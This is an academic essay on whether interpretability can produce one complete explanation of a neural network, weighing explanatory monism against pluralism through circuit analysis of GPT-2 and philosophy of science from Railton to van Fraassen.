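# Whether interpretability can yield a single complete explanation of a neural network

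## What a complete explanation of a neural network would be

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple calculations. Programmers choose the form of the calculations, and an automatic training process sets most of the numbers in them. Neural networks now write text, label images and play board games, but the people who train them mostly cannot say how a network arrives at a particular output. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, explains a network's behaviour by the causal roles of its internal parts. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook set this branch the goal of "holistic" explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model.

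Whether a neural network has a single complete explanation is disputed. Explanatory monism is the view that a system has one complete, correct explanation, and that useful explanations are parts or approximations of it. Explanatory pluralism is the view that a complex system has several valid explanations, and that no single explanation replaces them all.

### Weights, activations and layers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. A neuron receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Programmers choose the number of layers and neurons before training, and training sets the weights and biases. The weights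 and biases then stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

A very small network that computes exclusive or (XOR) illustrates all of this. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two neurons, P and Q, sit between the inputs and the output. P adds the two inputs. Q adds them, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is P minus twice Q. For the inputs 1 and 0, P is 1 and Q is 0, so the output is 1. For 1 and 1, P is 2 and Q is 1, so the output is 0. Given the form of the calculation, nine numbers (six weights and three biases) specify the whole network.

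A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of ordinary neurons called a multilayer perceptron. The heads and blocks add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers use as input. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use widely, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

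### One sentence as a test case

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced a task called indirect object identification (IOI), which uses unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary". In each sentence, an opening clause introduces two names, the main clause repeats one of them as its subject, and the model should supply the other. The sentences come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, so a positive score means the model ranks the right name above the wrong one.

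Wang and colleagues describe a three-step recipe that a person could use to do the task: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The task has remained in use because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains that the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and that the experimenter controls how the sentences vary.

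To say how a model does this, researchers need units other than the neuron. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that the internal variables of a network typically lack any interpretation, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they take to represent some property of the input, such as "this name has occurred before". Sparse autoencoders are one tool for finding them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that some writers use "feature" for the internal pattern and others for the property itself, and that the two uses invite different research questions. One question is which properties a model represents, and the other is which of its internal patterns represent them.

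A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. They usually draw it as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and multilayer perceptron blocks, with an edge from one node to another wherever the first's output feeds into the second. Researchers have proposed several circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small.

### Ablation and patching

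Most of the evidence for such claims comes from two kinds of intervention experiment, in which the experimenter changes activations inside the network and observes the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Setting Q to 0 in the XOR network leaves only P, so the network outputs 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1. The outputs for the other three input pairs are still correct, so Q matters only in this case.

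In a large network it is less obvious what counts as removing a component. Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0. Wang and colleagues object that 0 is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average activation as a kind of constant, so they use mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a reference set of sentences. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) argues that substituted values often retain traces of the original information and that only zero eliminates it. The choice affects what a circuit has to achieve, because a circuit that performs the task when everything outside it is set to its average may fail when everything outside it is set to 0. A circuit that still performs the task under zero ablation is a standalone circuit, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls a sheaf.

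Patching writes in an activation from another input. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes it as three runs of the model. For IOI they might go like this:

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence, where the right answer is "Mary".
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the value saved from the first run.

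If the output shifts towards "John", the overwritten activation carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. If the output doesn't change, that suggests the information lies elsewhere but doesn't prove it.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two directions of patching, which can disagree about which components matter. Copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a working run tests whether the original activations are necessary for it. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, a researcher who corrupts them one at a time sees no effect and may conclude that neither matters. If both components have to work together, restoring only one of them has no effect.

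### Why the list of weights does not explain

Anyone with a trained network's file can read every weight and compute every activation, which isn't possible with a brain. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, grant that this amounts to "a complete description of the network and its computations", but add that nobody they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. For GPT-2 small, the description contains more than a hundred million numbers. Anyone can use them to calculate that the model predicts "Mary" next, but doing the calculation doesn't show that the repetition of "John" contributed to the prediction.

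Lillicrap and Kording argue that the list is not compact. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play, and a person who has learnt them understands the game. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and any handful leaves out much that matters. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that capable networks resemble Go. Much of what such a network has learnt consists of peculiarities of the world that no short principle generates. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and often held by children or clowns.

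One conjecture is that any explanation of a neural network short enough for a person to grasp will leave out a great deal. The argument for it rests on analogy and on how far engineers had managed to shrink image classifiers by 2019. Its proponents allow that an "intermediate language" might one day describe trained networks compactly.

### Coverage, uniqueness and purpose-independence

The word "complete" runs together three claims about an explanation.

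Coverage is how much of the network's behaviour and internal computation the explanation accounts for. Even a perfect account of indirect object identification (IOI) would cover only one narrow skill of a model that has thousands.

An explanation of a given behaviour is unique if it is the only one that meets a given standard of validity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. Because the definition fixes both the behaviour and the standard, explanations of different behaviours, or at different levels of detail, can coexist without being evidence against uniqueness.

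Purpose-independence is the property that the best explanation is the same whatever anyone will use it for.

Whether a complete explanation is unique depends on the standard for completeness. Suppose any output above one half from the XOR network counts as a "yes". In an arithmetic explanation, P counts the inputs that are on, Q detects that both are on, and the network subtracts 2 from the count when Q is active. In a logical explanation, P signals "at least one", Q signals "both", and the output means "at least one and not both". Both explanations correctly predict the network's yes-or-no answer for all four input pairs, after any ablation of P or Q, and after any patch from another input. A stricter standard that also required predicting P's exact activation would rule out the logical explanation, which does not distinguish an activation of 1 from an activation of 2.

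An explanation can be unique but cover very little of a network. If a network has a thousand outputs, and one of them depends on a single input through a single chain of neurons, then only one minimal circuit can account for that output, but that circuit doesn't explain the other 999.

The list of weights has coverage and uniqueness but not purpose-independence. If the standard demands every number in the network's own format, only one list qualifies, and it omits nothing. That list is the best possible account for running a copy of the model, but almost any rough summary is better for predicting which kinds of sentence the model gets wrong.

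An explanation can also be independent of purpose without covering everything or being unique. For example, a neuron might multiply two positive numbers by 1.0001 and 0.9998 and add the results. "It adds them" is the best account for predicting, teaching and repairing, as long as nobody cares about the small error, which the account leaves out. The account also isn't unique if the standard is to match the neuron's outputs to within a tenth of a percent, because "it doubles both, adds them and halves the sum" meets that standard too.

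### "Completeness" as circuit researchers use it

Papers on circuits use a technical measure called completeness, which is much narrower than any of this, alongside another called faithfulness. In general, faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the network's internal computation, not just its outputs. Circuit papers usually compare only outputs, and count a circuit as faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit.

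Wang and colleagues saw that this is not enough, and gave a toy case. A model contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, side by side, and gets the right answer if either works. C₁ alone reproduces the output and so passes as faithful, although the model uses C₂ too. To catch the omission they require the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage. Write M for the model, C for the circuit, and F for the average score on the task. Then for every subset K of the circuit's parts, the difference

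|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small, where "∖ K" means "with K knocked out". Choose K = C₁. The circuit now has nothing left, the model still has C₂, the difference is large, and C₁ fails. The drawback is the number of subsets. A circuit of 20 parts has over a million of them, so researchers can only sample.

Yu and colleagues consider such sampling unreliable and instead use a single test, in which they remove the whole circuit and check whether the rest of the network can still do the task. If it cannot, the circuit is complete. This test is the K = C case of the earlier condition, and many later papers use "complete" in this sense. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes running the circuit alone as a test of sufficiency and running its complement as a test of necessity.

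A circuit can pass this test and still be unable to do the task, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains. If a behaviour needs two components together, removing either one breaks it, so a circuit containing only one of them is complete by the complement test. If either component is enough on its own, a circuit containing only one is faithful but incomplete. Researchers therefore need to test for both faithfulness and completeness, and a circuit that passes both tests still explains only one task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) says that a circuit with both properties "should be relatively unique", but neither test establishes this.

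### Three questions about "Mary"

Suppose that GPT-2 small has just completed the sentence with "Mary", and that three people want an explanation.

An explanation of why the model answered "Mary" depends on the alternative, because "why Mary and not John?" and "why Mary and not Alice?" call for different experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence, in which John gives something to Mary, for use in patching. If other names fill the same grammatical places, patching locates where the model represents the names. If Mary replaces John as the giver, patching traces information about which name is the indirect object and where that name appears. If a third person, Alice, is the giver, no name occurs twice, and patching identifies components that respond to the repetition.

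Another person wants to know whether the model will fail on new sentences. The three-step recipe is more useful for this than any map of components. For example, a passage might say that John and Mary went to the store, then that Mary had a good day, and then that John gave a drink to someone, whom the model must name. Both names now occur twice, so the recipe drops both and leaves no name to output. Anyone who believes the model follows something like the recipe has a reason to try such sentences, and Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to construct theirs. But the person asking also needs to know how far the recipe holds beyond the templates, and patching results apply only to the kinds of sentence used in the experiment.

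The third person is an engineer who wants to change the model's answer and asks which part to alter. The recipe doesn't help, because it doesn't identify any parts. The engineer has to know where the relevant components are, what they do in unrelated text, and whether other components would take over their function if they were removed.

Williams and colleagues draw the pluralist conclusion from differences of this kind. They argue that a way of dividing a network into parts is a tool, and that its worth depends on whether the aim is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. A monist can reply that the three answers are parts of one full account, and that each person needs a different part. The examples do not refute that reply, but they show that the full account must be one that people can consult, because the list of weights also implies all three answers and nobody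 can read them off it.

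## Arguments from the philosophy of science for and against a single explanation

The monist reply about "Mary" is that three people with three questions need three parts of one full account. Philosophers of science were debating this idea decades before the first large language model, mostly with examples from physics and biology. Peter Railton gave the best-known version of the monist view.

### The ideal explanatory text

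"Because the rock contains uranium" is a good explanation of why a Geiger counter clicks near a rock, although it states no law of nature and leaves out how uranium decays and how Geiger counters work. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, holds that such statements count as explanations because they carry information about what he calls the ideal explanatory text. For an event with causes, this text consists of law-based accounts of every node and link in the causal network that led to the event, the mechanisms involved, and derivations of all the laws.

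Railton also requires the text to be closed under causal dependence, reduction and supervenience (the relation in which higher-level facts cannot change unless lower-level facts change too). The text therefore includes the causes of everything in it, and covers the same events at every level, from the particles up to the click. If time has no beginning, or divides without limit, the text is infinite. Railton thinks scientists aim to be able, in principle, to produce any part of the text, rather than to write all of it. They divide the work, so a chemist may leave the question of where the reagents came from to a cosmologist.

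On this view, explanations differ by degree, and an explanation ranks higher the more questions about the ideal text it enables someone to answer. A textbook derivation of a decay rate ranks much higher than "The muon decayed because it was unstable," which reveals only that the cause lay in the particle itself and not in a collision.

Very abstract explanations belong in the ideal text as much as detailed causal histories do. Physicists explain why a gas stays near equilibrium by counting possible arrangements of its molecules, without following any actual molecule. Railton assumes classical physics for the sake of argument, so that each gas has one definite history, and asks how averages over arrangements that the gas never had could explain its state. He answers that they reveal a property of the causal process, namely that almost any starting arrangement would have led to the same large-scale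 result. He compares this to learning that a world war would have come about even without the bomb in Sarajevo.

The ideal text has full coverage by definition. Railton assumes more than he argues that it is unique, since he defines it relative to "a correct theory of the lawful dependencies of the world" and assumes there is one such theory. He doesn't claim that the explanations people actually give are independent of purpose. He says that even scientists who could produce any part of the text would fit their explanations to the needs of the occasion.

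Wesley Salmon's view of explanation gives a reason to expect a single explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he took explanations to be things or structures in the world, and he contrasted this "ontic" view with "epistemic" views, on which explanations are representations. If the explanation of an eclipse is the moon's position between the sun and the earth, then many diagrams, equations and sentences can describe that one explanation. An explanation in this sense can exist even if nobody can state it. Salmon's view also leaves open whether one description of the causal structure is better than all others.

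### Which details belong in an explanation

A text that contains everything has the same fault as a list of weights, so monists need a way to decide what to leave out. The "new mechanists", philosophers who think explaining in biology means describing mechanisms, have debated what to leave out using one case especially. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The equations derive the pulse from how the cell membrane's permeability to sodium and potassium ions changes with voltage. They give a role to channels that open and close, but omit the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Carl Craver, a leading new mechanist, therefore called the model a "mechanism sketch" rather than a fully satisfactory explanation.

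Critics answered that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. For example, a detailed description of one kind of channel molecule doesn't explain why nerve cells with different channel molecules produce similar pulses, because the explanation has to lie in something the cells share.

Craver denies ever holding that more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he argues that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate pragmatic reasons to omit things. He and David Kaplan later proposed a more exact standard, which they named after Salmon. Kohar's *Mechanistic explanatory texts* describes the standard as applying to a contrast between the phenomenon, P, and something that could have happened instead, P′. A mechanism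 is Salmon-complete for that contrast if it includes every component factor that bears on why P occurred and not P′, and no others. Explaining why a nerve cell fired instead of staying at rest may therefore require a different set of factors than explaining why its pulse lasted one millisecond instead of two.

This definition is much weaker than the word "complete" suggests. Each contrast has exactly one complete set, but that set covers only that contrast. It's also hard to know when a set is complete. Tudor Baetu's *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* proposes testing this by simulation, which means building a mathematical model from the known components and seeing whether they suffice to reproduce the phenomenon. Success is evidence that nothing essential is missing, but it doesn't rule out a different set of components that would also have passed.

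The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Strevens's procedure for finding the details relevant to an explanation. It starts with premises that describe every physical influence on an event and together entail that the event occurred. One then deletes each premise that the entailment doesn't need and replaces the others with the weakest versions that still suffice. To explain why a rock broke a window, one would replace the rock's exact mass with something like "heavy enough" and delete the flight of each splinter. To explain why the window broke into exactly those pieces, one would have to keep most of the detail. Strevens also requires cohesion, meaning that the alternatives a premise leaves open must be close to each other in terms of fundamental physics. Otherwise, one could keep weakening the premises until the cause was "a rock or a sonic boom".

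The procedure also accounts for some of the falsehoods in good explanations. A common derivation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, assumes that the molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but Strevens points out in *Depth* that the collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law, so the false assumption distorts nothing relevant.

However, deletion doesn't always leave a single explanation. If two rocks hit the window at the same moment, and either would have broken it, one can delete either rock but not both, so there are two minimal explanations. A monist can insist on naming both rocks, much as the completeness condition of Wang and colleagues requires both of the identical chains in their toy model, but that explanation isn't minimal. When causes are redundant, the smallest sufficient explanation differs from the one that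 includes every contributing cause.

### Explanations as answers to why-questions

Bas van Fraassen approached explanation from the side of the person asking. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and identifies a why-question with three items, Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩:

- Pₖ, the topic, is the proposition for which the questioner wants a reason.
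- X, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic.
- R, the relevance relation, fixes what kind of thing may count as a reason.

Van Fraassen uses the example of a warped conductor in a power station. In one version of the question, the topic is that this conductor warped, the contrast class contains one alternative, that it kept its shape, and the relevance relation admits events that led up to the warping. Someone answers, "Because moisture condensed in a switch." On van Fraassen's definition, this is a direct answer if the condensation is relevant in the required way, and it is true if the conductor warped, it did not keep its shape, and moisture did condense in the switch. The word "because" only signals that the reason is of the kind requested.

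Changing any one of these items can change which answer is suitable. If the question is why this conductor warped rather than the neighbouring one, moisture that affected both equally is a poor answer because it doesn't favour one over the other. If the engineers already know the sequence of events and want the standing conditions that made it possible, a suitable answer might be a magnetic field of a certain strength. The relevance relation may also concern a function. "Because the heart pumps the blood through the arteries" and "to bring oxygen to every part of the body tissue" both answer the question of why blood circulates, and neither makes the other redundant.

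Van Fraassen applies the same idea to the direction of explanation. Trigonometry lets us calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the length, but most people think the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. In van Fraassen's story, a chevalier says he built his tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year, and that the height accounts for its long shadow. In a housemaid's version, the shadow helps to explain the height. She says he chose the height so that the shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love to a woman he later killed.

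I'm not needed to settle which version is true to see how a monist would respond.

The example supports pluralism less than it first appears to. The two stories disagree about the chevalier's motives, which are matters of fact. Even in the housemaid's version, his wish for a long shadow determined the tower's height, and the shadow itself came later.

Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen's relevance relation is unconstrained. According to Lloyd and Anderson's *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993), Salmon used this objection to argue that a purely pragmatic theory has no room for objective relevance, and suggested Railton's ideal text to fill the gap. Van Fraassen does let in almost anything at first, including "spells cast by witches", but he removes bad answers later by evaluating them against accepted science. He considers how probable the answer is, how far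 it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. In one of his cases, a university admits women at a lower rate than men, but only because more women apply to departments that reject most applicants. "Janet is a woman" looks like a reason for her rejection until someone adds that she applied to the history department, because her sex doesn't affect the odds once the department is known. Van Fraassen says he is less confident in his account of how to evaluate answers than in the rest of his theory.

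His account is an argument against purpose-independence, because interests help fix the contrast class and the relevance relation. It doesn't show that one fully specified question has several equally good answers. Monists can also try to accommodate the contrasts within a single explanation. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that "Why P rather than Q?" and a plain "Why P?" should be read as equivalent. If so, changing the contrast just changes what needs explaining, and the ideal text can include an entry for each contrast.

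### Trade-offs and idealization

Population geneticists describe a population by its genotype frequencies and leave out age and density, while population ecologists track age and density but treat each species as genetically uniform. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that a single model including everything would have too many parameters to measure and equations too hard to solve, and that any solution would be too complicated to understand. For a neural network, mainly the third obstacle remains.

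Levins concluded that modellers cannot maximize generality, realism and precision at the same time. A fisheries biologist may give up generality to forecast one stock of fish accurately. Physicists who moved into ecology often gave up realism, using simple equations that apply widely and yield exact numbers. Levins preferred to give up precision and ask only whether a quantity would rise or fall. He also recommended using several models with different simplifications, reasoning that a result they all share probably doesn't depend on any one false assumption. In *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, Weisberg (2006) interprets the justification of multiple idealized models as the core of Levins's paper.

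Orzack and Sober (1993) object in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that the three properties cannot always vary independently, so no trade-off would be necessary. For instance, a growth equation with a term for crowding includes the equation without it as a special case. The larger equation applies to more populations and includes more of the real causes, so it is both more general and more realistic. Levins replied that they had treated his remarks about the practice of building models as a classification of finished models. Jay Odenbaugh defends him along similar lines in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, arguing that the trade-off arises because biological systems are complex and "our limitations are severe".

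This defence upholds Levins's argument but weakens the case for pluralism. If the trade-off comes from limited time, measurement and comprehension, then no model is best for every human purpose, but a complete account is still possible in principle. Some conflicts between precision and generality don't depend on human limits. For example, "this bird lays exactly four eggs" is more precise than "this bird lays between two and eight", but it is true of fewer species. Even so, a sufficiently long text could contain both statements.

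Ronald Giere drew a stronger conclusion from the partiality of models. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) he compares scientific knowledge to colour vision. People with three types of colour receptor can distinguish reds from greens that look alike to people with two. The world constrains what both groups see, but what they see also depends on their visual systems. Giere holds that instruments and theories likewise yield knowledge only from a perspective. A hydraulic engineer treats water as a continuous fluid, while someone who studies diffusion treats it as molecules. A monist will say that physics explains both kinds of colour vision and the success of the fluid model. Giere answers that physics is itself a perspective, though it may be a much broader one. His answer counts against a single explanation only if two perspectives conflict about the same thing and no broader perspective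 resolves the conflict.

Angela Potochnik's argument concerns idealizations, which are assumptions that scientists know to be false. Strevens defends them when they distort only factors that make no difference to what is being explained. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Potochnik argues that scientists also idealize away causes with substantial effects, because those causes fall outside their interests. For example, evolutionary biologists who calculate which behaviour would leave the most offspring often omit the genetics of inheritance, although the genetics can affect what evolves. She holds that such a model explains by showing a causal pattern, and that which pattern is worth showing depends on the research. Potochnik (2021), a response to Strevens, also ties explanation closely to the creation of understanding. Her argument counts against purpose-independence and against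 the coverage of actual explanations, since on her account omissions are a lasting feature of explanations.

### Compatible and rival explanations

Two explanations are compatible if both can be correct, typically because they answer different questions. They are rivals if they answer the same question and cannot both be correct. Many arguments for pluralism establish only that a phenomenon can have several compatible explanations, which few monists deny.

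In the standard example, David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which to explain any system that processes information: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry the algorithm out. A cash register computes sums, because the rules of addition suit combining prices (the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods). It may represent prices as decimal digits and add from the right, carrying as it goes. Either toothed wheels or electronic circuits can do this. Explanations compete only when they are at the same level. If one engineer says that a given register adds in decimal and another says that it adds in binary, they have to open it to settle the dispute, because both methods produce correct totals.

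Sandra Mitchell's integrative pluralism holds that compatible explanations can still need combining. One example is the division of labour in colonies of social insects, where some workers forage while others tend the young. One model traces this to genetic differences in how readily workers respond to a stimulus, another to learning, and another to where in the nest a worker is. The models don't contradict one another, because each describes what a single cause would do by itself. In a real colony the causes act together, so biologists have to integrate the models. Mitchell doubts that there is a general theory of how to do this, since the mixture of causes varies from case to case. Although she rejects a single theory for all colonies, her position is closer to monism than its name suggests, because an integrated account of a particular colony could still be the only correct one.

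The atomic nucleus is a harder case for a single explanation. The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid whose particles interact strongly with their neighbours, and it explains roughly how much energy holds nuclei together and why heavy ones can split. The shell model treats the particles as moving nearly independently, and it explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable. The models describe the same particles in conflicting ways, even though they explain different facts. Railton classes the liquid drop as an idealization of an actual process, and accepts that scientists may disagree about which models belong in an ideal text. A monist expects the underlying quantum theory to show why each model works where it does.

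Philosophers call rival explanations underdetermined when the available evidence is not enough to choose between them. A set of such explanations is called an equivalence class. A new experiment often settles the choice, but the problem lasts when no experiment could settle it, as in one case from classical mechanics.

Consider a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance q from its resting point. Lagrangian mechanics describes the state by q and the velocity v, and uses the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

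L = ½mv² − ½kq²

Its law of motion is d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q, which gives m·dv/dt = −kq. Hamiltonian mechanics describes the state by q and the momentum p, and uses the total energy:

H = p²/2m + ½kq²

The Hamiltonian description of a mass on a spring has two laws, dq/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q = −kq. Substituting p = mv gives the same motion as the Lagrangian description, so no measurement of the spring could favour one over the other. In general, p = ∂L/∂v and H = pv − L convert one description into the other whenever the momenta determine the velocities, as they do in ordinary mechanical systems.

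The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations can still look like different explanations. Physicists often derive the Lagrangian law from a principle about the whole path, which is that small changes to the actual path between two fixed endpoints leave the total of L over time unchanged, to a first approximation. The Hamiltonian equations give the rates of change at a moment from the state at that moment. Jill North has argued that the Hamiltonian formulation comes closer to the real structure of a classical world because it needs less mathematical structure, while Erik Curiel has argued that classical mechanics is Lagrangian. Others regard the two as notations for a single theory. If they are right, the spring's motion has one explanation that can be written in two ways, but if North or Curiel is right, the formulations are rivals and the choice between them rests on something other than prediction.

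### Whether pluralism is only a fact about human limits

A monist can use Railton's ideal text to accept most of these arguments but deny their conclusion. On this view, there are many explanations only because people with different interests ask different questions, and because they need simplified models when they cannot handle the whole. Each good explanation still gives information about the same text. Someone with unlimited memory and patience could know the whole text and would not need to choose between the ecologist's model and the geneticist's.

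Pluralists can reply that even an explainer with unlimited memory would need to select which facts to mention. Someone who knows the position of every molecule in a window still has to decide what to tell a child who asks why it broke, and reciting everything would not show that the rock mattered and the colour of the curtains did not. Monists can reasonably answer that which factors made a difference to the breaking is an objective matter, so the ideal text can include those facts too, and the question then determines which of them to mention. Strevens's procedure is meant to identify the factors that make a difference. The pluralist reply therefore establishes that the best explanation varies with the question, which counts against purpose-independence but not against coverage or uniqueness.

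Idealization is a harder problem for the monist, because a false statement cannot be part of a true text. The monist has to translate the false statement into a true one, so that "the molecules never collide" becomes "collisions make no difference to Boyle's law". This doesn't work for Potochnik's cases, because the omitted genetics does make a difference. The monist can fall back on Railton's view that an explanation may convey some information while misrepresenting the rest, as when a correlation identifies a real cause but misses an intervening variable. That seems to me the weaker part of the monist's position.

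Someone who takes this position can still claim that people learn about the text from such models, but has to count what biologists consider good practice as a defect.

It is also unclear what makes the text ideal. If Craver is right that scientists often have legitimate reasons to leave things out, then a shorter explanation is better than the complete one for many purposes, and perhaps nobody would ever be better off with the complete one. A monist can answer that the text is ideal as a standard for measuring how much an explanation conveys, just as a full-scale survey is a standard for maps even though nobody wants a map at full scale. The monist can then still claim that the text covers everything, but not that it is the best explanation regardless of purpose.

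Underdetermination is the only argument here that can't be answered by appealing to human limits. Unlimited memory would not help anyone decide between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian accounts of a spring, because the two agree on every possible observation. The monist has to hold either that they are one account in two notations, or that one of them is correct for reasons beyond the evidence. The first answer is more plausible in this case, because exact rules translate each account into the other. Other pairs of explanations may have no such translation. They might agree on every observation that anyone has made, or even could make, and still assign different roles to the same parts. An explanation could then be complete without being the only one. Whether this ever happens depends on the system and on what investigators can observe and change inside it.

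## Whether a trained network contains its own correct explanation

Researchers can read and change every number in a trained network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. If so, researchers use this access to discover explanations rather than devise them, and a proposed explanation can be wrong even when it predicts every output.

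### The ur-explanation

The argument starts from generalisation, a network's ability to give good answers for inputs that were not in its training data. A network can generalise only by exploiting regularities, or structure, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate with compressibility. A pendulum's successive positions have structure because one equation and a starting state reproduce them all, whereas a list of random numbers has none. Training examples inherit structure from the world, and a network that generalises has acquired internal structure that approximates the world's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of this learned structure the "ur-explanation", after the German prefix meaning "original". It consists of computations over representations and covers a stated range of inputs.

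The ur-explanation has much the same role as Railton's ideal text, but it leaves far more out. It differs from the trace, which is the record of every calculation the network performs on an input. A trace is always available and even amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi class it as a trivial explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They also accept that some ur-explanations will be uninteresting, since a network may have memorised its answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

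### Matching activations layer by layer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation has "explanatory faithfulness" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. They also give a measurable definition, in which an explanation E is faithful to a model M over a set of inputs D to the extent that the activations sᵢ that E predicts at each layer i closely match the model's own activations xᵢ. Circuit papers usually use a much weaker test that compares only the outputs.

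In the XOR network, the explanation "the output is the gap between the two inputs" is correct for all four input pairs, but it isn't faithful in this sense because it predicts nothing about P and Q. The explanation "P adds the inputs and Q detects that both are on" is faithful. For the inputs 1 and 1, it correctly predicts an activation of 2 for P and 1 for Q.

However, two different explanations can be equally faithful. Q adds the inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. When each input is 0 or 1, the result always equals the product of the inputs, so "Q multiplies the inputs" predicts the same activations for all four pairs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the causal structure to match at every stage, but that doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because in both the inputs affect Q, and P and Q affect the output. The explanations differ only for inputs outside D. If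 both inputs are one half, their product is a quarter, but Q is 0. Someone who reads the weights can see that Q doesn't multiply, which can't be determined from the matching activations on D.

### The argument that there is only one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that the ur-explanation is unique, and they refer readers to an appendix for the argument. The appendix adapts the No Miracles Argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous as a defence of scientific theories. Satellite navigation depends on predictions from the theory of relativity. If relativity were far from the truth, the success of those predictions would be a miracle, so it is more reasonable to think that relativity is roughly true and that the things it describes exist. The appendix applies this reasoning first to networks and then to researchers' explanations of them:

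1. Neural networks, like good scientific theories, make accurate predictions about new data.
2. This would be a miracle if their representations and computations corresponded to nothing in the world.
3. So a successful network contains real representations, and an ur-explanation in terms of them.
4. Suppose that a researcher's explanation E predicts the activations at every layer, and that intervention experiments confirm that those activations are representations.
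5. It would be another miracle if E managed this without resembling the ur-explanation.
6. So E is probably close to the ur-explanation.

Step 4 uses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for a representation. A pattern of activations represents a property, such as "this name has occurred before", if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and an experimenter can patch the pattern in to make the network respond to an input without the property as if it had it.

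In the appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi then conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and "are to be unique". None of the six steps supports uniqueness. Steps 1 to 3 show at most that a network contains one or more ur-explanations, and steps 4 to 6 assume that there is only one for E to resemble. If two very different explanations both predicted the activations well, the argument would give equal reason to think that each was close to an ur-explanation, which could be true if the network had two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi repeat the uniqueness claim in a footnote to the version published in a conference's proceedings.

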